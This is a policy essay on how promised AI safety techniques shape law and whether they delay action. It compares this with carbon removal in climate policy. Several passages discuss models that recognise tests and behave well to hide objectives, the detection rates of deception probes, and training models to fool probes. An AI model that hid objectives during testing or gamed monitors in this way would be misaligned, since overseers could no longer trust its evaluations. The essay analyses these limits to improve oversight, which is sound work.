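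Money can move between fields more easily than people can, because a foundation can fund an advocacy group as readily as a laboratory. The summit attendees who ranked technical research well behind advocacy and policy in February 2026 may have thought that technical research had received too much money, or that advocacy had become more urgent. Rejected applications would again be better evidence of displacement. A foundation that funded interpretability after rejecting a policy group for lack of money has chosen one over the other, but a foundation that never funds policy work hasn't diverted money from it.

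Attention may be scarcer than either, since a legislature has time for only a few AI bills in a session. But a promise about a technique can also draw attention to policy. Amodei used his case for interpretability to ask governments for disclosure rules and export controls, and some readers who were interested in the science may also have formed an opinion about chip exports. Technical and institutional work can also depend on each other. A law that requires companies to test their models needs tests that work, and an independent inspectorate needs people who can run them. The two compete more clearly when a funder or official expects the technique to make the reform unnecessary.

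## How expected techniques become legal requirements

Governments can act on a promise about a safety technique by requiring companies to use it, requiring them to disclose how they use it, paying for its development, or imposing a broad duty and letting others decide later which techniques satisfy it. The choice matters most when the technique works less well than promised. If a law requires a particular test and the test turns out to be poor, legislators have to amend the law or let companies keep running the test. A disclosure rule works better in that case, because a company can disclose that the technique failed. A government that only funded research loses just the money it spent.

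### Four routes into policy

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "perform model evaluation" with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, and document the work. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties, such as notifying the Commission, and gives 2 August 2025 as the obligations' start date. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches.

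A duty to use state-of-the-art tools assumes that suitable tools exist, but the legislators did not name any. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that this leaves companies to define evaluation while researchers still disagree about how to do it. The paper describes a similar approach in the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework calls for documented test sets and metrics without saying how much evaluation is enough, and the Food and Drug Administration asks for evidence suited to a system's intended use without setting a minimum score. Regulators have good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, which would soon be out of date.

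Article 55 therefore belongs partly to the fourth route. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills the gap for now. Companies that sign it agree to run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply. Because the standard is the state of the art, a new technique can become part of the duty without a vote in any parliament. If the companies and the EU's AI Office come to regard interpretability tools as standard practice, Article 55 would in effect require them. Promises about a technique, as well as results, can thus influence what the law requires long after it has passed.

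California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires disclosure but makes no technique compulsory. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This resembles the last step of the promise-requirement cycle, except that the company writes the requirement itself. The risk of a penalty also gives a careful company a reason to put less in its framework.

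New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so companies would have needed a way to judge that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The White House (2026) has proposed a policy framework that would override state AI laws, but Congress would have to pass it and was still deadlocked on AI at the end of September.

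The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* treats interpretability as something to develop. Under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", it recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to rely on where lives are at stake. The plan mainly directs federal agencies and does not require companies to use interpretability. The recommendation is a weak pledge of resources because it specifies no amount, and the word "breakthroughs" implies that the techniques are not ready.

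Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It creates no legal duty, but the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord doesn't specify what the evaluations should cover, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

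Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to get into them. The outside auditors are supposed to overcome this difficulty. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the companies were "creating technologies to advance the safety of AI". He made this promise about future techniques just as the government decided to rely on self-regulation.

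In December the companies agreed to the dates set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors normally compare a company's conduct with a standard, but those hired in December will start work before the standard exists. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hiring an auditor is a resource pledge, which the company keeps as soon as it signs the contract, whether or not the audit can show that the controls work. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if the answer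 were accreditation.

In June 2026, Newsday reported, President Trump signed an order for the government to examine the most advanced AI systems for national-security risks for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. In August the leading companies accepted a framework for these reviews, but the government did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Outside researchers therefore cannot criticise its choice of tests.

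The table gives each instrument's main route and its status in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Main route | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required use | State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Later standards | Detailed evaluation practices that help to show compliance with Article 55 | Published, voluntary to sign |
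| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Duties close to California's | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| US AI Action Plan | State funding | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Adopted in July 2025, no duty on companies |
| White House Accord | Later standards | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December |

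### Where California's duty came from

California's duty to publish risk assessments goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. Ziosi traces the "trust but verify" approach of SB 53 to that report. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check their claims.

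The experts' evidence came largely from the history of other industries. Tobacco and oil companies, for example, knew about the harm their products caused long before the public did. This history is a strong argument for disclosure and outside examination of products. It has no bearing on whether an evaluation can detect a dangerous model, and the experts could recommend publishing test results without believing that a model that passes is safe.

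*Model evaluation for extreme risks* had already claimed in May 2023 that evaluations could support this kind of decision. Toby Shevlane wrote it with 20 co-authors, several of them from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper said that evaluations "will become critical for keeping policymakers and other stakeholders informed". This is a promise because it names a technique and a benefit, and gives companies and governments a reason to build up evaluation. Few such evaluations existed at the time, so the case rested mainly on argument. The paper also warned that evaluations would miss some dangers, including models that deliberately behave well during testing.

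By 2025 the leading companies were already running dangerous-capability tests and publishing the results, so California's legislators may have just written existing practice into law rather than acted on this promise. Comments on the March draft and the legislature's drafting notes would help show whether anybody claimed more for the tests than Shevlane's group had, and whether legislators believed those claims.

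Public bodies still largely lack the verification ability expected of them. A year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and the other writers conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They defend the act as a way to generate evidence for later laws, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the governor's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, which the act covers. Such moves are common in a small field, but they reduce the number of people who can check companies from outside.

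### What a clean test record can show

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments already expected too much from tests. They use "behavioural assurance" to mean evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers judge a model by its outputs. They believe governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control and has only limited capacity to cause a catastrophe.

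The central term is fragile assurance. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a company may be right that its model has no hidden objective, but if its only evidence is a set of faultless test transcripts, that evidence does not justify treating the matter as settled.

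A model that hides a property during a test can leave the same record as a model without it. Suppose testers put 1,000 tempting situations to two models, only one of which has a hidden objective, and that model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Both models give 1,000 good answers, so the testers cannot tell from the transcripts which one has the hidden objective, and another 1,000 situations of the same kind would not help.

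The strength of this argument depends on how well models can hide their objectives. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always pass their tests, the chance is still 10 per cent after it passes. If the tests would expose the objective 60 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 4 per cent, and a detection rate of 99 per cent would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, as long as the testers know the detection rate. They can estimate it by planting faults in models and counting how many they find, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

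Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a capability is present, because a model that displays a capability in a test has that capability. They also accept such tests as evidence about bias, robustness under specified conditions and narrow limits on capability. They regard safety cases built on these tests as legitimate evidence too. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. They object only when behavioural tests are used to claim that a dangerous hidden property is absent.

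To find out how common the problem is, they compiled an inventory of 21 documents. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines that 13 jurisdictions have issued since 2019. The other four are included for comparison, among them the vetoed SB 1047 and companies' own safety frameworks. For each document, they recorded what developers must do, what would have to be true of the model for that requirement to be meaningful, what evidence counts, and how much access to the model is needed to get that evidence. The levels of access, from lowest to highest, are asking the model questions, reading documents about it, seeing its activations, and having its weights and training data. States that can compel access have a separate level. They then compared the access needed with what outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute usually had in 2024 and 2025, and called any shortfall the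 audit gap.

They found a gap for at least some claims in every instrument they rated. Singapore's AI Verify programme came closest to avoiding one because it mostly covers properties that outsiders can test, such as bias. They rated most of the others amber, meaning that better access could close the gap, but rated SB 53, SB 1047 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems red. The AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can "correctly interpret" its output, but sets no standard for how accurate the explanation must be. A picture that highlights influential parts of the input might satisfy the wording and still misrepresent how the system reached its answer.

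The ratings are less reliable than they look. Seth and Sankarapu record the same level of access for SB 53 and Article 55, behavioural tests plus documents, yet rate one red and the other amber. The ratings differ because they think SB 53 implies that a developer can show its model has no hidden objectives. The act requires companies to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise what they found, so a company could comply while admitting that it cannot rule out hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this in an appendix, where they accept that many instruments require an accountable process rather than a verified result. They are also wrong that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although it is one of only four instruments they checked against the legal text.

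The inventory is therefore better read as a set of illustrations than as a measurement, but the argument about test records doesn't depend on it. Assurance becomes fragile when someone, such as a minister or a company's press office, treats a disclosed test result as proof that there is no hidden danger. This can happen under a modestly worded law as well as an ambitious one.

### Evidence from inside the model

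Seth and Sankarapu want lawmakers to state what tests can establish and to set different standards for claims about hidden properties. For those claims they propose adding evidence from interpretability, through a voluntary pilot rather than a legal duty. A company would make a specific claim, for example that its model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, and support it in three ways:

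- A probe would show whether the model's activations identify a request as one it should refuse.
- Activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values with values from another input, would show which components cause the refusal.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show whether the mechanism appeared during that training.

An outside verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment, with a fixed computing budget and minimum scores that the company could not lower. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the claim failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale patching are already feasible in such an environment for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The full procedure is not yet feasible for the largest models, which Article 55 and SB 53 mainly concern. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a company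 could include a verifier's certificate in a submission under Article 55.

In the best result they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a monitor with those error rates checking 100,000 responses would flag about 1,000 honest ones along with nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones. They also cite the planted-fault exercise that Amodei used as evidence for interpretability. The weakest team in that exercise had also been denied data that the others could use, so the comparison does not show how much the tools themselves helped.

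Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this kind of evidence could become fragile. A probe may give the right answer on test data because it detects something that merely accompanies deception. A company could also train its model to produce good probe readings, the practice Amodei warned against. They reply that three independent kinds of evidence are less likely to mislead than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask companies to support. Governments could narrow those claims now, without waiting for interpretability to improve.

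The figures for evaluators' access may already be out of date, because OpenAI's embedded assessments give outside organisations a closer view of its models than evaluators usually had in 2024 and 2025. But OpenAI offered that access voluntarily, and neither Article 55 nor SB 53 entitles an independent evaluator to it.

### Does legal demand improve the tests?

A defender of these laws can accept all of this and still think lawmakers were right to act before the tests were good enough. People often learn to measure something well because someone requires them to measure it. A company has little reason to pay for a test that may reveal a hidden fault in its product, so researchers who could build one have few customers. A legal duty to test would give them more, and regulators who read many bad submissions would learn what a good one contains. On this view, the vagueness of "state of the art"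 is an advantage because the duty becomes stricter as the tests improve.

The history of car emissions gives this reply some support. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced pollution while it was running, so their test results matched those of clean cars. In 2013 researchers used portable equipment to test the cars on the road and measured far more pollution. American regulators accused the company of cheating in 2015, and two years later the EU began adding road tests to its approval process. The researchers had legal limits to compare their readings with, and the law then created demand for the better test.

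However, the official emissions test had misled regulators for years, and it changed only after a scandal. Cars are also easier to check than AI models, because anyone with the right equipment can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe. Researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's hidden objective directly, and more demand for one will not produce it if the problem is too hard.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed under the AI Act. Of the questions relevant to regulation, 61.6 per cent tested whether models make things up and 31.2 per cent tested how reliably they perform. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously, although companies and state institutes test such abilities privately. If legal demand leads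 to better tests, as its defenders expect, public benchmarks should start to include questions on these abilities.

Caban also argues that errors in evaluating AI agents multiply. In an invented example, the choice of tasks preserves 70 per cent of what a test is meant to measure, simulated users preserve 80 per cent of that, and the scoring preserves 75 per cent of the remainder, leaving 42 per cent. Multiplying the percentages this way is a rule of thumb. In the accompanying survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no measure of how far scorers agree beyond chance. Caban suggests that when a score decides whether a company may release a system or has complied with a rule, agreement should reach at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

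Demand may also go unmet for economic reasons. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a benchmark as something that wears out. A question distinguishes between the best models only while it is near the limit of what they can do, and it loses value sooner if it leaks into their training data. As models improve, test-makers need rarer and more expensive experts to write replacements. A good test also benefits many people who never pay for it. If a test is worth $10 million to society but its maker can recover only $2 million, the maker will not spend $3 million to build it.

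A legal duty to test lets test-makers earn back more, because companies have to buy tests. But a company that only needs to comply tends to buy the cheapest test the regulator accepts, so this demand improves the science only if the regulator rejects poor tests. Esposito and Zhang recommend lasting public investment, independent governance and a pool of questions in current use that test-makers keep secret while publishing their procedures. The defender's argument is therefore strongest when a state both requires evaluations and pays to improve them, which combines two of the four routes.

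Several developments would show that the measurement was maturing. Independent teams with the same access to a model would reach the same verdict and publish their failures. Testers would find, at a known rate, faults that others had planted in models trained to hide them. A regulator would reject a company's evaluation because better methods had become available. More auditors and longer reports would be weak evidence, since the tests could still be the same.

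Seth and Sankarapu name three findings that would make them substantially revise their position if they emerged within two or three years. The first is that evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model, which would be good evidence for the defenders. The second is that the internal evidence Seth and Sankarapu propose works no better than well-designed behavioural tests. This would count against their remedy, but behavioural tests might still be inadequate. The third is that oversight bodies regularly accept evidence about a company's processes as sufficient. This is a poor test of the argument, because Seth and Sankarapu warn that commercial and political pressure leads governments to accept convenient evidence.

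Even if evaluations improve, it will be hard to tell whether the law was responsible. SB 53 took effect in the same year as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which gave companies and governments another reason to invest in testing. If evaluations improve faster for the risks that the laws cover than for comparable risks they don't cover, that would suggest the law contributed, especially if the faster progress began soon after the legal duties took effect.

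The accord will be an early sign of what companies are willing to let outsiders check. If the internal standards due on 31 January 2027 specify which faults a test must detect and how often, an auditor can conclude that a company has failed to meet them. If they require only that the company run tests, the auditor can confirm little more than that it ran them.

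## Whether the promise of a future technique delays action now

A legislator who expects a much better safety technique in a few years may prefer to wait for it rather than write a rule around today's tests. Deterrence by promise occurs when people weaken or delay available measures because they expect a better technique later. Researchers have studied it most in climate policy, where they call it mitigation deterrence. In *Life in the hole*, Markusson, McLaren and colleagues define this as the prospect of smaller or later emission cuts once someone introduces, or merely considers, another way of dealing with climate change. They avoid "moral hazard" because it suggests one person weighing known risks. Delay can also build up through politics and habit without anyone choosing it.

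### Carbon removal in the climate models

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson divide three decades of climate policy into five phases. In each phase, governments framed the goal differently and expected different technologies to help them reach it.

| Goal | Summit | Expected technologies | Progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
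| Stabilise greenhouse gases | Rio, 1992 | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon | Britain's nuclear revival produced one plant |
| Cut emissions by a set percentage | Kyoto, 1997 | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture | Fuel switching spread, but carbon capture hardly left the research stage |
| Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide | Copenhagen, 2009 | Carbon capture, alone or with bioenergy | Negligible use |
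| Stay within a total carbon budget | Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Bioenergy with carbon capture, other carbon removal | Mostly hypothetical |
| Limit the rise in temperature | Paris, 2015 | More kinds of carbon removal, perhaps reflecting sunlight | Unproven at scale |

Carbon capture takes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust and stores it underground. Bioenergy with carbon capture does this at a power station that burns wood or crops. Since the trees and crops absorbed carbon from the air as they grew, the process could in theory remove more carbon than it emits.

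Both technologies influenced policy long before anyone had built them at scale, because modellers included them in integrated assessment models. These are computer models of the economy and the climate that search for the cheapest way to meet a target. McLaren (2020), in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, explains that once carbon capture was an option, the cheapest simulated path kept coal and gas plants running and added carbon capture to them later. The models also discount future costs. At 5 per cent a year, for example, $100 spent in 30 years counts as about $23 today. The option to add carbon capture later and the discounting both favoured slower cuts in the near term. As real emissions kept rising, carbon capture went from a way to save money to something most scenarios needed to meet their targets. Modellers then added bioenergy with carbon capture, which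 was easy because the models already contained both parts.

McLaren and Markusson stress that scientists and modellers can promise a future technique sincerely and still cause delay, which may become visible only in hindsight. A modeller who added carbon capture was trying to answer a reasonable question about costs, and a minister who read the results could reasonably conclude that slower cuts would still meet the target. Commercial interests can add to the delay. Oil companies, for example, invest enthusiastically in machines that capture carbon from the air. Markusson and colleagues cite an estimate that the planet could warm by another 0.7°C if countries rely on the carbon removal assumed in the models and it never happens.

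The evidence that promised carbon removal delays emission cuts is strongest in models, where researchers can see future removal replacing present cuts. It is weaker for governments, which might have cut emissions just as slowly without carbon capture and justified the delay some other way. In *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) similarly found that researchers commonly accept that this delay occurs in modelled pathways, but disagree about the real world, depending on whether they study individuals or political and economic structures.

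*Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay* introduces a set of European case studies that examine the structures behind delay. In Denmark, biochar, a kind of charcoal that can store carbon in soil, gained a surprisingly large role in climate policy, which made it easier to leave the country's livestock-heavy farming as it was. Several groups promoted biochar for their own reasons, and their combined efforts created the risk of delay. Markusson, Buck and the other editors argue that deterrence is too bound up with the wider economy to isolate in a single piece of evidence. They may be right, but this also makes the claim that deterrence occurs hard to refute.

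People seem to recognise deterrence more easily in the past than in the present. *Attractions of delay* reports on nine workshops that McLaren, Willis and colleagues held in 2018 and 2019 with 66 academics, industry staff, campaigners, students and others. Participants accepted that climate action had a long history of delay, but some struggled to accept that carbon removal might be causing more of it now. The workshops cannot show how common deterrence is, because the researchers built it into every scenario they presented.

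### Does hearing about a remedy reduce support for action?

Researchers have tested a simpler version of the idea by telling people about a climate technology and measuring whether they then care less about cutting emissions. The Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) describes two American experiments of this kind. The researchers varied whether people read about carbon removal and, in the second experiment, whether they also read about the effects of climate change. Any loss of support for emission cuts was very small.

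Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, showed Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group to about 340,000 users. One advertisement asked people to sign up for a newsletter to support the group's work on reducing emissions. Another made the same request but first described carbon removal and told readers not to let it distract them. Among liberals, 2.06 per cent signed up after the first and 1.32 per cent after the second, which suggests that mentioning carbon removal deterred some of them. But when the advertisements asked people to "like" the group instead, the figures for liberals were 2.70 and 2.60 per cent, too close to count as a difference. Merk and Wagner conclude that there was no consistent effect in either direction, and they acknowledge that clicking on an advertisement is a very small action.

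Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran a more careful test with 2,284 Americans, though it concerned reflecting sunlight rather than removing carbon. Participants read about sunlight reflection, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. To hide the purpose, everyone also read about abortion and gene editing. They earned up to 30 pence for correctly answering questions on the texts and could give money to charities, including climate charities. The researchers also recorded clicks on climate petitions and support for a carbon tax. Reading about sunlight reflection had no detectable effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out a sizeable one.

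Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, ran a group experiment that varied how well sunlight reflection would work and how certain its effects were. These conditions are closer to what promoters of a technology promise. People generally cooperated more on cutting emissions when the technology was available, but they cut less as it became more effective and more certain. A confident promise may therefore deter action more than a cautious one.

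These experiments don't refute McLaren and Markusson's history of the models. They measure what individuals do soon after learning about a technology, whereas the history describes how institutions relied on one for decades. A minister can plan around carbon capture even if the public has never heard of it.

Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, point out that governments or the public might also reject carbon removal because they think it will weaken emission cuts, even though climate targets probably require some of it. In their survey of 2,891 Americans, descriptions of the technology meant to raise or calm this worry changed support for it only slightly.

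### The argument applied to AI

The corresponding argument about AI has five premises:

1. People expect a technique that will make advanced AI much safer.
2. Decision-makers count it as partly delivered.
3. They therefore choose weaker or later measures than they otherwise would.
4. The technique arrives late or falls short.
5. The lost time cannot be recovered.

The expectation is easy to document. Amodei's essay and OpenAI's Superalignment announcement are both examples.

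There is less evidence that decision-makers count a promised technique as partly delivered. Climate models can include billions of tonnes of carbon removed by technology that has not been built, but AI policy has no equivalent. Company plans come closest. Amodei, for example, expected model scans to become part of Anthropic's testing, but he did not treat them as ready. When Jensen Huang promised new safety technologies at the signing of the White House accord, he did not say that they made laws unnecessary, though a listener might have concluded that they did.

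Politicians and companies that have argued against strict AI rules have often given reasons other than the promise of future safety techniques. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements that present regulation as a danger to growth or to America's lead over China. President Trump treated AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI and Google stressed global competition in their advice to the US government in March 2025. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

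Nobody in these statements argues that interpretability or better evaluations will soon make rules unnecessary. But Abiri selected the statements to illustrate the argument from competition, so they can't show how common other arguments are. Abiri also says that the competition argument rests on promises, such as that deregulation will bring lasting leads and greater security. However, a legislator who rejects a rule because of those promises is responding to a promise about national power, not about a safety technique.

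Amodei's argument against mandatory interpretability tests looks more like a case of a promised technique delaying action. However, he wanted to postpone a requirement to use the immature technique, not a measure that was already available. A clear example would be a lobbyist who opposed outside audits in 2026 by arguing that interpretability tools would do the job better by 2028.

It is too early to know whether most of these techniques will arrive late or fall short. For example, Amodei's estimate of when very advanced models can be diagnosed extends to 2035.

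Some delays can be made up later. Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2024 AI safety bill, but by January 2026 the state had a disclosure law in force, though without the earlier bill's audits. Other delays can do permanent harm. Climate policy had a technology that might later remove some of the carbon from the air, but nobody can recall a dangerous AI model once a company has published its weights, or undo a disaster that happens in the meantime.

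### What waiting costs

Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk of some disaster. A rule available now would cut this to 6 per cent. A future technique would cut it to 2 per cent if it works, which has probability *p*, and leave it at 10 per cent if it doesn't. The expected risk from waiting, in per cent, is

2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 8*p*.

Waiting is therefore safer than the rule only if *p* is greater than 0.5. If the technique's promoters put *p* at 0.8, waiting seems to leave a risk of 3.6 per cent, less than the rule's 6 per cent. But if the true figure is 0.3, waiting leaves a risk of 7.6 per cent. The added risk is the same whether or not the promoters believed their estimate.

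But a legislator could pass the rule now and also adopt the technique if it works. The expected risk is then 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 4*p*.

| Probability that the technique works | Wait | Rule only | Rule now, technique if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.6% | 6% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 6% | 2.8% |

Passing the rule now while also pursuing the technique leaves less risk than waiting, unless the technique is certain to work. But the promise makes the rule look less valuable. Adding the rule lowers the risk by 2.8 percentage points if the technique's chance of working, *p*, is 0.3, but by only 0.8 points if *p* is 0.8. A legislator who would pass the rule only if it removed at least 2 points of risk would therefore pass it at the true probability of 0.3 and reject it at the promised 0.8. McLaren and Markusson describe a similar effect in climate policy, where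 hopes for later options made costly but well-understood measures seem less urgent.

The calculation favours waiting by assuming that all the risk comes after the technique is due. If half of it comes earlier, waiting leaves 5 points of risk that the technique can't reduce, plus half of 10 − 8*p*, for a total of 10 − 4*p*. Waiting then at best matches the rule's 6 per cent, and only if the technique is certain to work.

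### When a rule and a technique exclude each other

Waiting makes more sense if the rule would make the technique less likely to succeed. If the rule lowers the probability of success from *p* to *q*, waiting is better only if *q* is less than 2*p* − 1. If *p* is 0.8, the rule would have to lower the chance of success to below 0.6 to justify waiting. If *p* is 0.3, no reduction would be large enough.

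Some rules might harm research this much. A ban on training larger models could deprive interpretability researchers of the models they most need to study, and extensive testing requirements could take up the time of engineers who would otherwise develop better tests. A requirement to publish existing test results is unlikely to do either. A ten-year ban on state regulation would limit states' options instead, since they could not act even after a technique had clearly failed.

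Saying that governments should both remove carbon and cut emissions is not enough to prevent the promise of removal from delaying cuts. *Beyond ‘doing both’* criticises companies, officials and researchers who call for both without specifying how much of each, or by when. It argues that the expectation of future removal can delay cuts even before anyone has invested much in removal, and recommends separate targets so that progress on one cannot hide a lack of progress on the other. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, similarly suggest that governments mandate cuts and near-term removal separately.

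Governments could do something similar for AI by giving audits or incident reporting a fixed start date, funding interpretability under a separate programme, and relaxing a rule only after the new technique has passed a test agreed in advance. This would be harder than in climate policy because safety has no unit like the tonne of carbon that would let governments calculate how many audits a working lie detector should replace.

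### Could safer techniques make developers race faster?

Even a technique that arrives on time may lead people to take more risk because they feel safer. This is called risk compensation, and evidence from other fields is mixed. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* cites research linking car insurance to more road deaths, but reports no evidence that seat-belt laws led to riskier driving.

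*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several economic models of how competition affects risk in AI. In one, by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race indefinitely when that risk is low but not when it is high. This may mean that a safety technique could encourage racing by lowering the risk, though the summary doesn't describe a test of this.

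An invented example shows how this could happen. Two developers compete, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one is fast, its chance rises to 60 per cent. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and the risk is 4 per cent if the winner was careful and 24 per cent if it was fast. Each developer wants to win without causing a disaster.

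Suppose two developers are racing, and the risk of disaster is 4 per cent with a careful approach and 24 per cent with a fast one. If both are careful, each has a 48 per cent chance of winning safely (0.5 × 0.96). A developer that switched to the fast approach would have only a 45.6 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.76), so both stay careful. If a new technique then halves the risk of each approach, to 2 and 12 per cent, staying careful gives each a 49 per cent chance, but switching gives 52.8 per cent. Each developer now does better by being fast, whatever the other does. Once both switch, the risk of disaster is 12 per cent, up from 4 per cent before the technique, and each developer's chance of winning safely has fallen to 44 per cent.

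A better technique would avoid this result. If it removed 90 per cent of the danger, both developers would still choose to be fast, but the risk would be only 2.4 per cent. The worst case is a technique that does nothing but that both developers believe has halved the danger. They would both choose to be fast, and the risk would be the full 24 per cent.

In this example, the technique makes regulation more useful. Without the technique, the developers are careful anyway, so a rule requiring care changes nothing. Once the technique has halved the danger, the same rule would cut the risk from 12 to 2 per cent. In the waiting calculation, by contrast, a better technique made the rule less useful because the developers' behaviour stayed the same.

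Real developers may respond less to the level of risk than modelled developers do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choice between safe and unsafe development depends mainly on the risk, their attitude to risk, or their position in the race. It found that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a technique that lowers the risk might do little to speed up the leader, and a company that has fallen behind might choose unsafe development whether or not the technique exists.

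### How AI differs, and when research strengthens rules

The climate comparison has one important weakness. Governments that postponed climate measures knew that burning less coal would reduce emissions, whereas many of the measures available for AI depend on evaluations that may miss hidden dangers. There may be no rule that cuts the risk from 10 to 6 per cent, as the calculation assumes. A legislator who waits for better tests may therefore be sensibly judging today's tests inadequate rather than trusting a promise. But this doesn't justify delaying measures that need no new technique, such as protecting whistleblowers or reporting serious incidents.

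Carbon capture could remain a promise for decades while emissions accumulated, whereas AI safety techniques may succeed or fail within a few years. That gives legislators an earlier chance to correct a mistake. But models also become more capable in that time, so a two-year delay may matter much more than it would in climate policy.

Safety research can also strengthen the case for rules by making the danger more visible. Some of the climate experiments found a similar effect. In a German study cited by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, people who read about reflecting sunlight became more willing to invest in cutting emissions. Merk and Wagner mention the possible explanation that the technology itself frightened them.

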